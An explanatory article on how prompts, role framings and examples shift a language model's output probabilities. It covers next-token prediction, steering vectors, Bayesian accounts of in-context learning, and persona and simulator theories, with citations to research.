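# How Prompts Steer the Outputs of Pretrained Language Models

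## What a prompt does to a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given an opening, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and drawing repeatedly from those probabilities produces new text. A prompt is the opening that a user or developer supplies. When "please avoid stereotypes" or "you are a careful doctor" is added to a question, the same model often gives a different answer. The usual explanation is that the model could already produce both answers, and the added words only made one of them more likely.

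### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written p(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". These probabilities sum to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the most likely next tokens are "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08).

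To generate text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. This is sampling. If the draw is "all", the next distribution puts 0.77 on "the" and 0.17 on "your". The text that a model produces after a given prompt is a continuation, and its probability is a product. "All the" comes out at 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a prompt c and a continuation of tokens y₁ to yₙ:

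p(y₁ … yₙ | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on the prompt, so the prompt's influence compounds. If an added phrase makes each of fifty tokens just 5% more probable, the whole passage becomes more than eleven times as probable. The model samples its tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how often the less probable ones come up. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers on different runs, so experiments on prompts usually compare rates over many answers.

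### Base models and post-training

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. In pretraining, an algorithm has the model predict each token in a large body of text in turn, and after each error it adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

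Predicting text well requires more than grammar. For example, continuing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic. Models learn stereotypes from the same training. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained on many examples of "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with male pronouns. Training presumably also provides material for avoiding stereotypes, since the web includes style guides and complaints about stereotypes.

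A base model continues text, which is different from doing what the text asks. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, because lists of exercises look like that. Developers address the problem in post-training, which changes the base model's weights to turn it into an assistant. They train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which one is better than the other, then on problems with checkable answers.

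### Changing the condition and changing the weights

A prompt changes the context and the intermediate numbers that the network computes from it, but not the weights. Its effect ends when the conversation does. In the formula above, a prompt changes c, while training changes the function p.

Prompting a language model with a text affects its predictions differently from training it on that text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, shows this in an experiment with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model prompted with the list assigns a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model trained on the list instead does not assign a high probability to 64 at the start of a text, although it picks up the pattern once a count is under way. Training makes counting lists more likely in general,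 while the prompt establishes that a count is in progress and has reached 63.

The same researchers also showed that an effect can cross from one side to the other. They recorded the probabilities that a model gave with a long prompt C in front, then trained models to give those probabilities without the prompt, by minimising

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, θ is the weights being trained, X is ordinary text, and D_KL measures how far the second distribution lies from the first. The result, called context distillation, behaved about as well as prompting on many of the tests, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a prompt or training produced it.

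In commercial products, the user sees only part of c. Developers put a system prompt before the user's text to set the model's task, role and tone. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long.

### Framings, roles and ethical instructions

A framing is any wording in a prompt that changes the ethical, social or professional setting of a task but not the task itself. For example, if the task is to finish the sentence "The nurse told the surgeon that", adding "This is for a hospital newsletter" is a framing. A role prompt is a framing that specifies who is speaking, such as "You are a head nurse". An ethical instruction is a framing that asks the model to behave morally, such as "Please do not rely on stereotypes".

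Role prompts are routine. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends opening with a sentence such as "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", and advises that even one such sentence makes a difference.

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which models labelled pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The models labelled each pair under a neutral prompt and under three others that leaned towards entailment, contradiction or uncertainty. The pairs and the permitted answers stayed fixed, so any difference came from the wording. Answers tended to drift towards whatever relation the prompt emphasised. SmolLM2 moved most, Mistral moved less, and Qwen stayed comparatively stable. SmolLM2 also classified less accurately under several of the prompts, so a framing can push a model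 away from the right answer as well as towards it.

Psychologists use "framing effect" more narrowly, for cases where phrasing the same question positively or negatively changes the response. *DeFrame* (2026) studies this narrower effect in language models and finds that such rephrasing substantially changes how biased a model appears.

### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each layer the network represents every token by a list of numbers, the token's hidden state. A layer does not replace this list. It adds to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and altering these internals, write the update, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

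xˡ⁺¹ = xˡ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

where xˡ is the residual stream at layer l. The feed-forward part treats each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens: at each position it scores the current and earlier positions for relevance and adds in a weighted mix of what they hold. So it falls to attention to carry the influence of "you are a head nurse" from the top of a prompt to the words further down.

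The prompt-induced shift is the difference between a model's hidden states when it runs the same task with and without a framing. One tool for interpreting this shift is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether a text is truthful, from the hidden states. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present but, as Zhang and colleagues also warn, not that the network uses it.

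A steering vector is a test of use. The researcher averages the hidden states over prompts that bring out a behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that bring out its opposite, and adds some multiple of the result while the model runs:

x̂ = x + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

The two averages are μ₊ and μ₋, and α sets the strength. If the output then changes as expected, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour. It is harder to tell what the direction represents, because the two sets of prompts may differ in more ways than the researcher intended.

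### The selection view

On the selection view, pretraining already supplied the behaviour, and a prompt only makes it more likely. For example, the model already had some probability of giving a careful answer to the bare question, and adding "you are a careful doctor" raises that probability without changing the weights.

Pretraining may produce organised patterns of behaviour, such as translating or writing like a cautious physician, which a prompt then brings out as a whole. This claim could be false, because a prompt might instead assemble a behaviour that no part of pretraining had produced, or change a few surface words and leave the rest of the answer as it was. The weaker claim that a prompt only draws out outputs that were "already possible" risks being trivially true, since a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero.

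Two works from 2021 gave the view its early form. Both concern models that are now far out of date, so they are included here as history. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, did better on many tasks when the prompt included a few solved examples, and people commonly took this to mean that it learned the task from them. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) objected that nobody could learn French from a handful of sentence pairs. They argued that the vocabulary and grammar had to be in the weights already, and that the examples served to locate the task.

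If so, a prompt with no examples should work as well, as long as it makes the task unmistakable. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two versions of GPT-3. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations.

| Prompt | Solved examples | Smaller model (Babbage) | Larger model (Curie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
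| Language names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the larger model, a bare layout of language names and colons with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding one example to the bare layout made it perform worse, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a connected story. The last row shows an early role prompt, in which a masterful translator "flawlessly translates the phrase". It scored three points higher than the bare layout on the smaller model and no higher on the larger, so most of its advantage over OpenAI's format probably came from making clear what should follow, and little from praising the translator.

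With OpenAI's original wording and no examples, the model often wrote another French sentence, or a row of blanks as on a school worksheet, instead of attempting a translation. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the output reflects "the ways any person could continue that prompt", and that a good prompt rules out the unwanted ways. Their evidence comes from one task, which they chose because of their budget, and they did not count the failed attempts. OpenAI's published score with 64 examples, 38.3 on what was probably the same larger model, was also higher than any score they obtained. Helping the model locate the task explains much of the gain from examples, though perhaps not all of it.

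Askell and colleagues extended prompting from setting a model's task to setting its character. They wanted a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and made a rough one from a base model by prompting alone. The prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. The team tested it on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using around two hundred comparisons between a better and a worse reply.

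The prompt improved the models' choices, and it helped larger models more. Harmlessness also improved, although none of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. This would be expected under the selection view, in which the conversations select a kind of speaker, including habits the conversations don't show. With the prompt, small models wrote worse computer code, while the two largest wrote slightly better code.

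Askell and colleagues' toxicity results are harder to interpret. Larger models produced more toxic text when they weren't given the prompt of fourteen conversations. Adding the prompt reduced toxicity, and after toxic openings the reduction was greatest in the largest models. But the request in the prompted condition also asked for "something non-toxic", so the drop reflects the combined effect of the conversations and an ethical instruction. Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting would be enough in the long run. A prompt may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training text, and an honest-sounding assistant in that text might well offer to book a flight, which the model could not do.

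Later work has kept the idea and narrowed it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the fourteen-conversation prompt as conditioning a predictive model so that helpful continuations become the most probable, and extends the account to assistants that have been through post-training. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes skill recognition, where the prompt selects a skill from pretraining, from skill learning, where the model learns a new one from the examples. In one line of experiments it reviews, transformers trained on a small set of linear functions behaved as if every new problem came from that set. With a larger training set, they began to fit new functions from the examples alone. Most models in this kind of work have fewer than six layers and never train on ordinary text,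 so it is uncertain how far the result applies to pretrained language models. It does show that a prompt can do more than select. The selection view looks safest for framings like "please avoid stereotypes", which contain no examples to learn from.

That leaves three questions. Does a framing select a task, a kind of document, or a kind of speaker? How do the hidden states computed from the framing affect the words the model produces? And was the behaviour there before post-training? The evidence from 2021 came from models without today's post-training. But someone who types "you are a careful doctor" into a current assistant is prompting a model that its developer has trained further, partly to respond to such requests.

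## A prompt as evidence about the source of a text

The opening words of a text carry information about who wrote it and what kind of text it is, and a program can predict the next token better if it uses that information. One way to understand a framing, then, is as evidence about the text's source. "You are a careful doctor" appears before some kinds of writing more often than others, and the model continues the text the way those kinds usually continue. Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much such evidence should change a prediction. Since 2021 researchers have argued over how closely language models follow it.

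### The formula

Suppose each text has an unobserved property that shapes what it contains, such as its author, its genre or the task it carries out. This is the text's latent concept. Given a prompt, every possible output has some joint probability with every possible concept, p(output, concept | prompt). Adding these up over the concepts gives the probability of the output, and splitting each into a product gives

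p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

For each concept, p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability that a source of that kind would continue the prompt with this output, and p(concept | prompt) is the probability that the prompt came from such a source. Bayes' theorem supplies the latter:

p(concept | prompt) = p(prompt | concept) × p(concept) / p(prompt)

The prior, p(concept), reflects how common sources with that concept are in the training text. The likelihood, p(prompt | concept), is the probability that such a source would produce the prompt. The denominator is the same for every concept and only makes the posterior probabilities sum to 1.

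These equations hold for any probability distribution, so they don't by themselves explain how a language model behaves. The empirical claim is that a trained network's predictions roughly match this sum, taken over concepts that correspond to real divisions in its training text.

### An invented example

Imagine training text with two kinds of source. Careful sources wrote 20% of it and careless sources wrote 80%. At a certain point in a text, a careful source writes something harmful with probability 0.05 and a careless one with probability 0.6. Without any framing, the chance of a harmful continuation is

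0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.49

Adding a framing that a careful source is 12 times as likely to write as a careless one multiplies the odds that the source is careful by 12. Those odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4, so they become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

| | Careful sources | Careless sources |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the framing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relative likelihood of writing the framing | 12 | 1 |
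| Probability after the framing | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a harmful continuation | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The chance of harm becomes

0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.1875

or about 0.19. The behaviour of each kind of source stayed the same throughout. The framing changed only how much weight each kind gets.

Evidence of this kind cannot push the chance of harm below 0.05, the rate for careful sources. A second framing of equal strength, if it were independent of the first, would lower the chance to about 0.065. Repeating the same sentence should do much less, because a source that has written it once is fairly likely to write it again, whether the source is careful or careless. A framing that both kinds of source write equally often would have no effect, however firmly it is worded, and one that careless sources write more often would raise the chance of harm.

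The example also assumes that a source that asks for care will write carefully, which is not true of all training text.

Log-odds are often easier to work with, because multiplying by evidence becomes adding. In natural logarithms, odds of 1 to 4 are −1.39. The framing adds 2.48, giving 1.10 (figures rounded), the logarithm of 3-to-1 odds.

### Hidden concepts in training documents

Researchers first applied the Bayesian account of prompting to solved examples, and only later to framings. In-context learning is the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why pretraining should produce this ability, given that ordinary text rarely consists of unrelated solved examples.

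Their answer was that ordinary documents are coherent. A biography on Wikipedia typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that recognises the pattern early will predict the rest of the page better. They represented this with hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving between unobserved states. In each state, a hidden Markov model emits a token, then picks the next state at random using a table of transition probabilities. In their setup, the latent concept is this table. To generate a training document, one draws a concept from the prior and uses its table for the whole document, so the training text as a whole is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

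Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". But the prompt is an unusual document, because "German" is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" instead of an occupation such as "physicist", as it would be in a biography. The prompt is therefore improbable under every concept, including the right one. Standard theorems about Bayesian learning don't cover this case, since they typically assume that the data come from the distribution the learner models.

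Xie and colleagues proved that inference can succeed anyway. Call the right concept θ* and a rival θ. After n examples, the likelihood of the whole prompt under θ, relative to θ*, is exp(n·rₙ), where rₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If rₙ settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially and only θ* is left in the sum. Each example pushes rₙ down, because its k tokens fit θ* better than θ, but the unnatural joins between examples may push it up. The right concept wins if, for every rival,

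Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KLⱼ measures how differently the two concepts predict the j-th token of an example, and the sum runs over all k tokens. The two error terms bound the effect of each example's abrupt start and of the separator between examples. Xie and colleagues call this condition distinguishability. When it holds, the model's top prediction converges to the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Longer examples make the condition easier to satisfy, since the left side grows with k and the right side does not.

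A rival that fails the condition must predict nearly the same tokens as θ*, so confusing the two adds limited error. Under some further assumptions, this extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

The theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that θ* is one of the concepts in it. The second assumption builds the selection view into the theorem. The proof shows that selection could work despite odd-looking prompts, but it leaves open whether prompts ever do anything else. It also describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, whereas "you are a head nurse" is a single sentence. The sum over concepts still applies to framings, as does the idea that evidence has to outweigh the oddness of the prompt.

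### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC. It has 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from a mixture of five concepts with vocabularies of 50, 100 or 150 symbols. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, on this dataset. They then prompted both with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

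They then removed parts of the setup. When they trained a transformer on documents from only one concept, adding examples to the prompt no longer helped. In-context learning also failed when the training documents contained every possible transition between tokens but in random patterns. The network needed documents that each followed one of several consistent patterns, not just varied text.

In-context learning also failed when prompts were built on five concepts absent from the training data. This result bears most directly on the selection view because it shows that, in GINC, the network could use a prompt to select among patterns it had already learned but not to learn a new one.

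Some findings went beyond the theory. With a vocabulary of 50, transformers of 12 and 16 layers predicted held-out training text equally well, but the 16-layer model scored 85% on the prompts and the 12-layer model 81%. An LSTM with about a quarter as many weights as the 16-layer transformer reached 96%, perhaps because its design resembles a hidden Markov model. Shuffling the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In some versions of the dataset, a prompt with no examples beat a prompt with a few, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the distracting structure of the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell had seen a similar effect in GPT-3, which translated worse with one example than with none.

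There is also the matter of how a transformer could do the calculation. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, pointed out that carrying it out directly takes more consecutive steps with every added example, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They proved that, as examples accumulate, the Bayesian answer approaches a weighted vote:

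ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new input, each xᵢ is an example input with label yᵢ, and K measures how similar x and xᵢ are. A single attention layer can compute something close to this, because attention also takes a weighted average. In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, researchers averaged the example labels by hand, using attention weights from individual parts of layers 16 to 21. The best of these reconstructions matched the model's own prediction up to 89% of the time. But such a weighted average ignores the order of the examples, so it cannot explain why shuffling them affects the prediction.

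### Adding up evidence in log-odds

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in 2025, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) extended the same idea from GINC, a toy dataset, to full-sized language models and got a formula that fits their behavior closely. They varied the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of a steering vector added to the hidden states.

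Bigelow and colleagues considered just two concepts, a persona and its absence. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of the persona equal its prior log-odds, b, plus the evidence from the examples. Every example in their prompts showed an answer that fits the persona, so the evidence should grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. In earlier experiments, however, later examples added less than early ones, following a power law. They therefore multiplied the evidence by N^(−α), which gives γN^(1−α), where γ sets how much the examples count.

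For steering, they assumed that the network represents the persona along a straight line in hidden-state space, so that a linear function of the hidden state gives the log-odds. Adding a steering vector with strength m then shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The whole model is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of an answer that fits the persona is p = σ(log-odds), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One line of the published derivation has a minus sign in front of the log-odds, which would make examples reduce the behaviour. It is a slip.

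The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, if b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of N, and the crossover without steering comes at 4² = 16 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers the crossover to 3² = 9 examples.

| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, steering adds 1 | Probability |
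|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.99 |

Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the probability by 3 points with no examples and by 23 points with sixteen. If a framing also adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, its effect should vary in the same way. It might seem useless on one prompt and decisive on another only because the second prompt had already brought the model close to the crossover. The framing from the invented example, which adds 2.48, would move the crossover in this case to the third example. This is an extrapolation, since Bigelow and colleagues did not test framings of this sort.

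Their main tests used questionnaires of 1,000 statements each, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether it would say each statement. The personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fit the persona was yes for half the statements and no for the rest, so a model could not match the persona by always agreeing. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 answered questions. For each combination of example count and steering strength, the researchers averaged the probabilities over 100 random prompts, which gave 725 averages per persona and model. They then fitted four numbers, a, b, γ and α.

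To test the fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted their results. On Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. This is impressive for a formula with four parameters, but the test is easier than it sounds, because the formula only had to fill gaps for a persona and model it had already been fitted to, and many of the curves stay close to a probability of 1 for much of their length. For the crossover points, which are harder to predict, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For traits that models already tend to claim, such as an interest in science, the correlation over all the measured probabilities was lower, at 0.87.

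The formula also has clear limits:

- It covers two concepts only, while a real prompt might be compatible with hundreds of kinds of speaker.
- Every model tested had been through post-training, and most had 7 to 9 billion weights. One larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, also fitted at r = 0.98 and took on the persona after only a few examples.
- The formula describes averages over many prompts, and fits single prompts less well.
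- In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. In the others it worked in only one or a few layers, and very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance.

Post-training suppresses several of these personas, so the prior b reflects the model after post-training and doesn't measure how common such speakers are in pretraining text. The formula also isn't purely Bayesian. If the examples were independent, strict Bayesian updating would require α = 0, with each example counting as much as the one before. With α = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. Bigelow and colleagues added this discount to fit the data.

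### Prompts that contradict normal usage

A model could easily have seen a yes to a cynical statement in pretraining. Bigelow and colleagues also tried a task where this is less obvious. The model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt rotate the meanings of the three labels, so the model must use each label in a way that contradicts its ordinary meaning. Llama learned to do this, and the formula again fitted well (r = 0.96), but Llama needed many more examples than it did for the personas.

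This looks like a counterexample to the selection view. Under Mao and colleagues' distinction between recognising a skill and learning a new one, the rotated labels seem to be a case of learning. A defender could reply that pretraining text includes codes, word games and documents that redefine their terms, so "a text with swapped labels" might be a concept with a very low prior. That would fit the large number of examples required. But this reply is too flexible, because someone can propose a rare concept to cover anything a model does. The GINC researchers knew the full list of concepts and could show that prompts failed outside it, but nobody has such a list for the web.

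Earlier evidence seemed to favour selection more strongly. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models on 26 datasets, with 16 examples per prompt and two ways of scoring answers for each model. Replacing the correct labels in the prompts with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source typically lowered it by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the more usual way of scoring.

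Min and colleagues concluded that a model uses the examples mostly to identify what kind of input to expect, which answers are allowed and how the text is laid out, and that it learned the link between inputs and labels in pretraining. They suspected that the same is true of instructions, which would prompt a model "to recover the capacity it already has". If so, it also applies to framings.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, reran the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They measured the probabilities the model gave to the right labels, which can fall a long way before the top answer changes. They also tested larger models and used as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Random labels clearly hurt performance under these conditions, and LLaMA-2 70B got worse on all nine tasks. Min and colleagues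 had tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights, and their 16 examples may have been too few for wrong labels to show their effect.

They also found a task that could not have been in the training data. Two of the researchers took private messages they had sent each other and asked LLaMA-2 models who wrote each one. Given labelled examples, the models did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did better than small ones. The models presumably knew from pretraining what telling two writers apart involves, but they had to learn these two writers' habits from the prompt.

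But when the labels in the examples went against the model's existing preferences, performance levelled off before the model fully adopted the new mapping. Extra instructions helped somewhat, but Kossen and colleagues found none that solved the problem. More recent papers disagree about flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared correct examples with inverted ones and concluded that small models cannot flip their labels. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with little more than a billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. The tasks and the number of examples probably account for part of the difference.

 

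Prompts with many examples can therefore produce both selection and learning, and pretraining influences the output most where the two conflict.

### Do models follow Bayes' theorem?

A model can use a prompt as evidence without using it correctly. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models meet a condition that every Bayesian learner must meet.

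Their illustration is a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported results. The order of the patients is irrelevant. Someone could ask a model to predict the next patient's result directly, or have it first invent results for several more patients and then make a prediction. Averaged over many such inventions, the two predictions should agree, because made-up patients contain no information about the drug. In symbols,

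p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁ … zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁ … zₙ)

where z₁ to zₙ are the observed results and k is any number of places ahead. This is the martingale property. A model that violates it changes its forecast, on average, by reading its own guesses.

Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a text version with symptoms and diseases. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

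Falck and colleagues acknowledged that long sequences are a severe test. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so somewhere in 100 steps. They therefore used short sequences, and the failures on bell-curve data came at 50 steps. The models are now old, and the data were deliberately simple. On coin flips, the base model GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be the cause. If so, the Bayesian account may describe base models better than the assistants people use.

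Later work mostly treats models as only approximately Bayesian. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) shuffles the order of examples and filters out generated data that break the Bayesian pattern. The test also can't always be used, because it requires a model that can generate the missing data from its own predictions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026), which studies transformers that choose actions, had to design two new variants before applying it.

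Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) gave the most direct reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They agree that a model cannot be exactly Bayesian if its predictions depend on the order of examples when that order is irrelevant. But they measure how much worse its predictions are than a Bayesian's, in bits, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. After 256 observations, the gap for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.020 bits per prediction with two possible outcomes and 0.039 with four. The gap for the 14B version was about half as large. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps any outcome from getting a probability near zero. On a harder task, predicting digits from a noisy linear relationship, the 7B model's gap was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs of numbers and 0.13 after 100.

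A model might get close to the Bayesian answer just by copying the frequencies in the prompt. The two methods differ when there is little data, because copying gives zero probability to anything that has not yet appeared. With little data, Qwen's predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, and with more data the difference disappeared, as expected.

Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. Small transformers trained without it gave the same predictions whatever the order of the examples. In Qwen, resetting the position of each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21. In a control task where the first example did matter, the same change made predictions much worse. A language model needs word order for nearly everything else it does, so some sensitivity to the order of examples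 may be unavoidable.

Transformers can do Bayesian inference better when trained for it. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers trained on statistical problems gave results similar in quality to those of standard Bayesian methods. So the architecture does not rule out accurate inference, but this result is weak evidence about what pretraining on the web produces.

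A framing such as "you are a careful doctor" differs from a series of coin flips because it is usually a single sentence, with no list to shuffle. The closest test is in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), which gave base models one piece of evidence about a speaker and measured how the log-odds changed. In one case, the speaker has been discussing literature and is about to name a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each author before and after the remark and, separately, the probability it assigned to an admirer of each author making the remark. By Bayes' theorem, the shift in log-odds must equal the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of the remark.

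Over 6,460 such comparisons, the actual and required shifts correlated at between 0.48 and 0.74 in the models that Imran and colleagues report in detail, and larger models generally did better. The models shifted in the right direction in 64% to 76% of cases. But the shifts were too small, at 0.30 to 0.48 units for each unit that Bayes' theorem required. The researchers don't know why, though the shortfall was greater when the model assigned the evidence a low probability.

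In the invented example, the framing should multiply the odds of a careful source by 12. A model that matches the best of these figures, moving 0.48 of the required distance in log-odds, multiplies them by about 3.3, which raises the probability of a careful source from 0.2 to 0.45. The chance of harm then falls from 0.49 to about 0.35, while a perfect Bayesian would reach 0.19. The largest model in the study had under 15 billion weights, and none had been through post-training, so current assistants may respond more strongly.

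## Why role prompts change what a model writes

In the test with Shakespeare and Austen, a remark served as evidence about the person who made it. A role prompt gives evidence about the speaker directly, but "you are a head nurse" can only change the output if the model has learned how head nurses differ from other speakers. Several researchers have argued that models learn such differences by predicting text, because what people write depends on what they believe and want.

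### From predicting text to modelling its authors

A model has to reproduce Barack Obama's positions and phrasing to continue one of his speeches well. Continuing a quarrel on a web forum is harder because the next reply depends on what two people want and how each took the last insult. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been trying to get the same job for months. David writes her a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only because he wants the job and Linda doesn't know that.

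Researchers call what the model learns here a persona, often without defining the term precisely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays the same. Persona and situation together predict behaviour, so a model that infers the persona can better predict the rest of the speaker's text.

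A persona is one kind of latent concept, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes base models as mixtures of personas. With enough representative data and perfect training, the probability a model gives each continuation of a conversation would match how often people continue it that way. Real models fall short of this, partly because web text is not a representative sample of what people say.

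### Agents, simulators and role play

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, started from how the training text came about. Imagine drawing a writer at random from a population, with beliefs B and desires D:

(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)

A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention that fits them, such as warning a customer about a fault, and then chooses words to carry it out. The training data contain the words but not the beliefs, desires or intentions. Writers disagree with one another, so the data as a whole are contradictory, but a single document is usually coherent. A model trained on many such documents does not start with any one set of beliefs. As the prompt gets longer, it narrows what a hypothetical author could believe and want, and the continuation follows from those constraints.

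In Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a GPT model is a simulator, rather than an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. *Janus Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that people thinking about future AI had mostly imagined those three. Janus called the characters in a GPT model's output simulacra, and compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people and have no goals, although some of the things that obey them do.

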